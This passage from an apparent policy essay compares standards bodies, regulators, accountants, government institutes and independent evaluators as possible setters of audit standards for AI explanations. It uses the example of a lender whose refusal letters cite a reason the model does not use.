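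The best-known ISO standard on AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation controls its use of AI. ISO doesn't issue certificates, so a lender that wants one hires a certification body. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets additional rules for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know.

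European committees can adopt international standards in full, and the Commission prefers them where they fit the law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit, because the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a lender no presumption of conformity with the Act.

A certificate also does not show that the lender's letters are accurate. Suppose the lender's written procedure for refusals requires an employee to look up the reason in the policy manual, a manager to approve the letter, and the company to keep a copy. A certification auditor picks five letters and correctly finds that staff followed the procedure each time. The letters still give the 35% debt ceiling as the reason for refusal, although the model contains no such ceiling.

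If the auditor resubmitted those five applications, they would probably find the fault. In the failed audit from the earlier example, 180 of 473 letters gave the wrong main reason. At that rate, five random letters would all be right only about 9% of the time. But if 5% of the letters were wrong, an auditor who sampled five would miss the problem 77% of the time.

Certificates also stay valid much longer than the results of a decision test. A management system certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. A lender that retrains its model every quarter would use 12 versions in that time, and the sample clause would require a new test for each one.

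A good standard for the loan would use both decision tests and organisational audits, because the audits can find things that the tests cannot. A test of the letters shows that the reasons they give are wrong, but an audit of procedures can show why. For instance, it might find that nobody had told the employees who write the letters to look at the applicant's score. It can also show whether the lender ever reviewed its list of districts.

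### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making these commitments binding.

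The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

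On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before the standards for its controls exist. The company also writes those standards itself. The auditor could start by examining how the controls work, but could not report whether they conform until the standards were written. If the company set a very undemanding standard, the auditor might have to report that its controls had passed. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

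The accord also does not settle who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, an evaluator might accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system, or a firm might help design the controls and then assess them.

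Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms could do this work. But the gap is real, and the December commitments, as Stan lists them, do not fill it because they don't define an external auditor. Desai's proposed remedies deserve more caution. Disclosing commercial relationships and limits on scope would help any reader of a report, but compulsory accreditation could exclude technical evaluators who have never worked in the assurance industry. Desai accepts that such evaluators have knowledge traditional auditors lack, and suggests accreditation only "where appropriate".

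### What the accounting profession offers

Accountants already have rules on evidence, sampling and independence, and dishonest auditors can lose their licences. The main professional body for US accountants is the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Many technology companies already buy its SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls for matters such as security and privacy.

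The AICPA has joined with AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, to offer SOC 2 together with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to Desai, the combination adds technical tests of the agents and repeats them every quarter as risks change. Quarterly tests would suit a lender that retrains its model every quarter much better than a three-year certificate. But the offering is for agents. SOC 2 can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and an accountant could complete an examination without checking whether the reasons in a refusal letter were true.

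Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, comes closest. A lender could promise customers that each letter names the input that counted most against them, and an accountant could then test whether the lender's controls achieved this. The accountant would still need a procedure like the sample clause for that test.

### Access on the company's terms

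Independent evaluators of the most advanced models depend on access that AI companies choose to give. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's terms. Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

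OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

These terms improve on ordinary black-box testing. The most important one is that the company gives up its veto, so it cannot suppress an unfavourable report outright. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous. The law gives examiners their access, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot end the arrangement, whereas METR depends on Anthropic for its access.

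In the loan case, if the lender redacted only its list of districts, the auditor could still report that the letters omitted a 15-point deduction, and applicants would learn what they needed to know. If the lender redacted any mention of postcodes, the report would be nearly useless to them. A three-month delay would also be serious, because a lender that retrains every quarter would have replaced the model by the time anyone read the report. An audit standard should therefore limit what a company can redact and how long it can delay a report, and should require the report to state where anything is missing.

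### A government institute under political pressure

A public body could test models without being paid by the companies that make them. In the US, the obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models.

CAISSI's independence from the White House is now in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI.

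In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The same investigation found that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, and none shows that anyone changed a test result. A government may also have good reasons to coordinate AI work centrally. But the White House is also negotiating commitments with the companies whose models CAISSI assesses, so it has an interest in how the results look. When CAISSI published its research, outsiders could at least check it for signs of pressure.

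### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Authority | Expertise | Access | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committees | Strong in the EU after citation, otherwise voluntary | Broad, largely from volunteers | None to the lender's model | Members may work for companies that will use the standard | Public enquiry, but unpublished minutes and finished texts for sale |
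| Sector regulators | Legal powers over the lender | Strong on credit, often weaker on AI | Can demand records | Separate from the lender, exposed to politics | Usually publish and consult on rules |
| Government AI institutes | Mostly advisory | Strong on advanced models | Usually by agreement | Separate from companies, exposed to politics | Varies; CAISSI has stopped publishing |
| Accounting profession | Over its own members | Evidence, sampling and controls | By contract | Detailed rules, but the client pays | Public standards, mostly private reports |
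| Audit firms | None beyond the contract | Varies by firm | By contract | The client pays | Mostly private reports |
| AI companies | Over their own products | Deepest knowledge of their models | Complete | None | They choose what to publish |
| Independent evaluators | None | Strong on testing models | As much as the company allows | Depends on funding and continued access | Can publish, with redactions or delays |

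For the loan, a sector regulator is the best body to set the claim and the error tolerance, because it has legal power over lenders and these choices affect people who have no seat on a technical committee. A standards committee could then write the detailed procedure, and licensed auditors could run it. AI companies and evaluators have the most technical knowledge, but they are the least suitable bodies to set the tolerance. A company would be setting the pass mark for its own product, and an evaluator may depend on that company's goodwill.

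This division would not remove the political risk. If an explainability test existed only as guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could abandon it as quickly as it withdrew its other guidance in 2025, whereas a formal regulation would be harder to withdraw.

### A standards board for AI audits

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual approach to setting standards is harmful as well as insufficient. They say that having many organisations write audit standards for a fast-changing technology produces inconsistent standards that companies can ignore. They propose a permanent board that would develop audit methods and keep revising them. Their models include aviation, nuclear power, medicines and financial accounting, where institutions maintain the rules as well as publishing them. They also want auditors to examine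 both how a company develops a system and the finished product.

EN 18286 supports part of this argument. The Commission made its first request in 2023 and cited the resulting standard more than three years later. A fixed text written that slowly can hardly keep up with methods of testing AI. The accord supports another part, because its six signatories could each hire an auditor who works to a different standard.

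A new board could retire old standards and settle conflicts between them if regulators agreed to follow it. A committee that writes one document and moves on does not do this. Without any powers, a new board would only add to the number of standards.

A board could meet the objection that the science is too unsettled to standardise by approving methods for particular uses as the evidence for them improved, and withdrawing approval when a method failed. Changing one input and resubmitting the application is already a settled method for a simple credit model. Mahale's finding that two defensible ways of looking for a circuit usually lead to different claims is a good reason not to approve circuits as evidence of why a model refused a loan. The board would have more trouble with language models, for which even the direct tests need many repetitions.

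The hardest objection to answer is that the industry could capture the board. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of these people work for the companies that build the models. Financial auditing provides a partial answer. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. A public agency appoints the board's five members, and only two of them may be or have been certified accountants. Fees on companies and brokers pay for the board. An AI board could limit the seats for people with industry ties in the same way. However, AI auditing lacks the large profession and settled concepts that accounting had in 2002.

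### Making audits compulsory

Even a well-run board achieves little if companies can decline the audit. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for mandatory audits by professionals. A lender whose letters are wrong has little reason to volunteer, and without an audit, applicants cannot tell it from a good lender. A legal duty would require both to be audited, and a licensed auditor would risk their career by approving false letters.

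New York City's hiring law shows that a duty to audit can achieve little when enforcement is weak. A supporter of mandatory audits could fairly reply that better enforcement would solve much of this problem. For instance, if lenders had to register every model they use, a regulator could immediately see which ones had no audit.

Desai, who sells such services, nonetheless warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers, and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. The sample clause costs less to apply to a simple model, so it would give lenders a modest incentive to choose one. That may be desirable when the simpler model is about as accurate.

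The client usually pays the auditor, even when the law requires the audit. An auditor who wants to be hired again may be lenient with the client, and one who also sells the client consulting has more income at risk. To limit these conflicts, the law that created the US accounting board bans auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. A regulator could go further by assigning each lender an auditor, paid from a common fund to which all the lenders contribute.

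Manheim and colleagues' argument also raises a problem of timing for mandatory audits. If the law requires audits before anyone has agreed on the tests, auditors will have to invent their own, causing the confusion that the proposed board is meant to prevent. But waiting for a complete set of standards could let lenders send false reasons for years. The sensible course is to start with narrow claims that auditors can already test, such as whether the main reason in a refusal letter is the real one, and leave broader claims about a model's reasoning until the methods improve.

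### Which bodies have written an explainability requirement

Most of these candidates have written nothing that a lender could fail for giving a false reason.

| Body or agreement | What it provides on explanations | Could the refused applicant's letter fail? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit regulators | Regulation B requires specific and accurate principal reasons | Yes |
| ISO and IEC | TS 6254 describes methods; ISO/IEC 42001 lists explainability as an optional objective | Not under TS 6254; under 42001, only if the lender adopts the objective and has no process to meet it |
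| CEN and CENELEC | No heading on explanations in the enquiry draft of EN 18286; drafts on transparency and oversight | Not yet |
| US standards institute (NIST) | Voluntary principles, including accuracy | No |
| AICPA and AIUC | Examinations of controls and tests of AI agents | Only if the lender's own commitments cover its reasons |
| White House accord | None of the dated commitments concerns explanations | No |
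| Anthropic and OpenAI agreements | Terms for access and publication | No |

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The principle of explanation accuracy is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. This principle is close to the claim in the sample clause, and the lender's letter plainly violates it. But NIST did not set a sample size or an error tolerance, and no lender has to follow the principles.

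The US credit regulators are the furthest along, because the commentary on Regulation B already restricts the choice of baseline. To turn that restriction into an audit test, they would have to specify how many letters to check, how many may fail, and what access the auditor gets to the applicants' scores.
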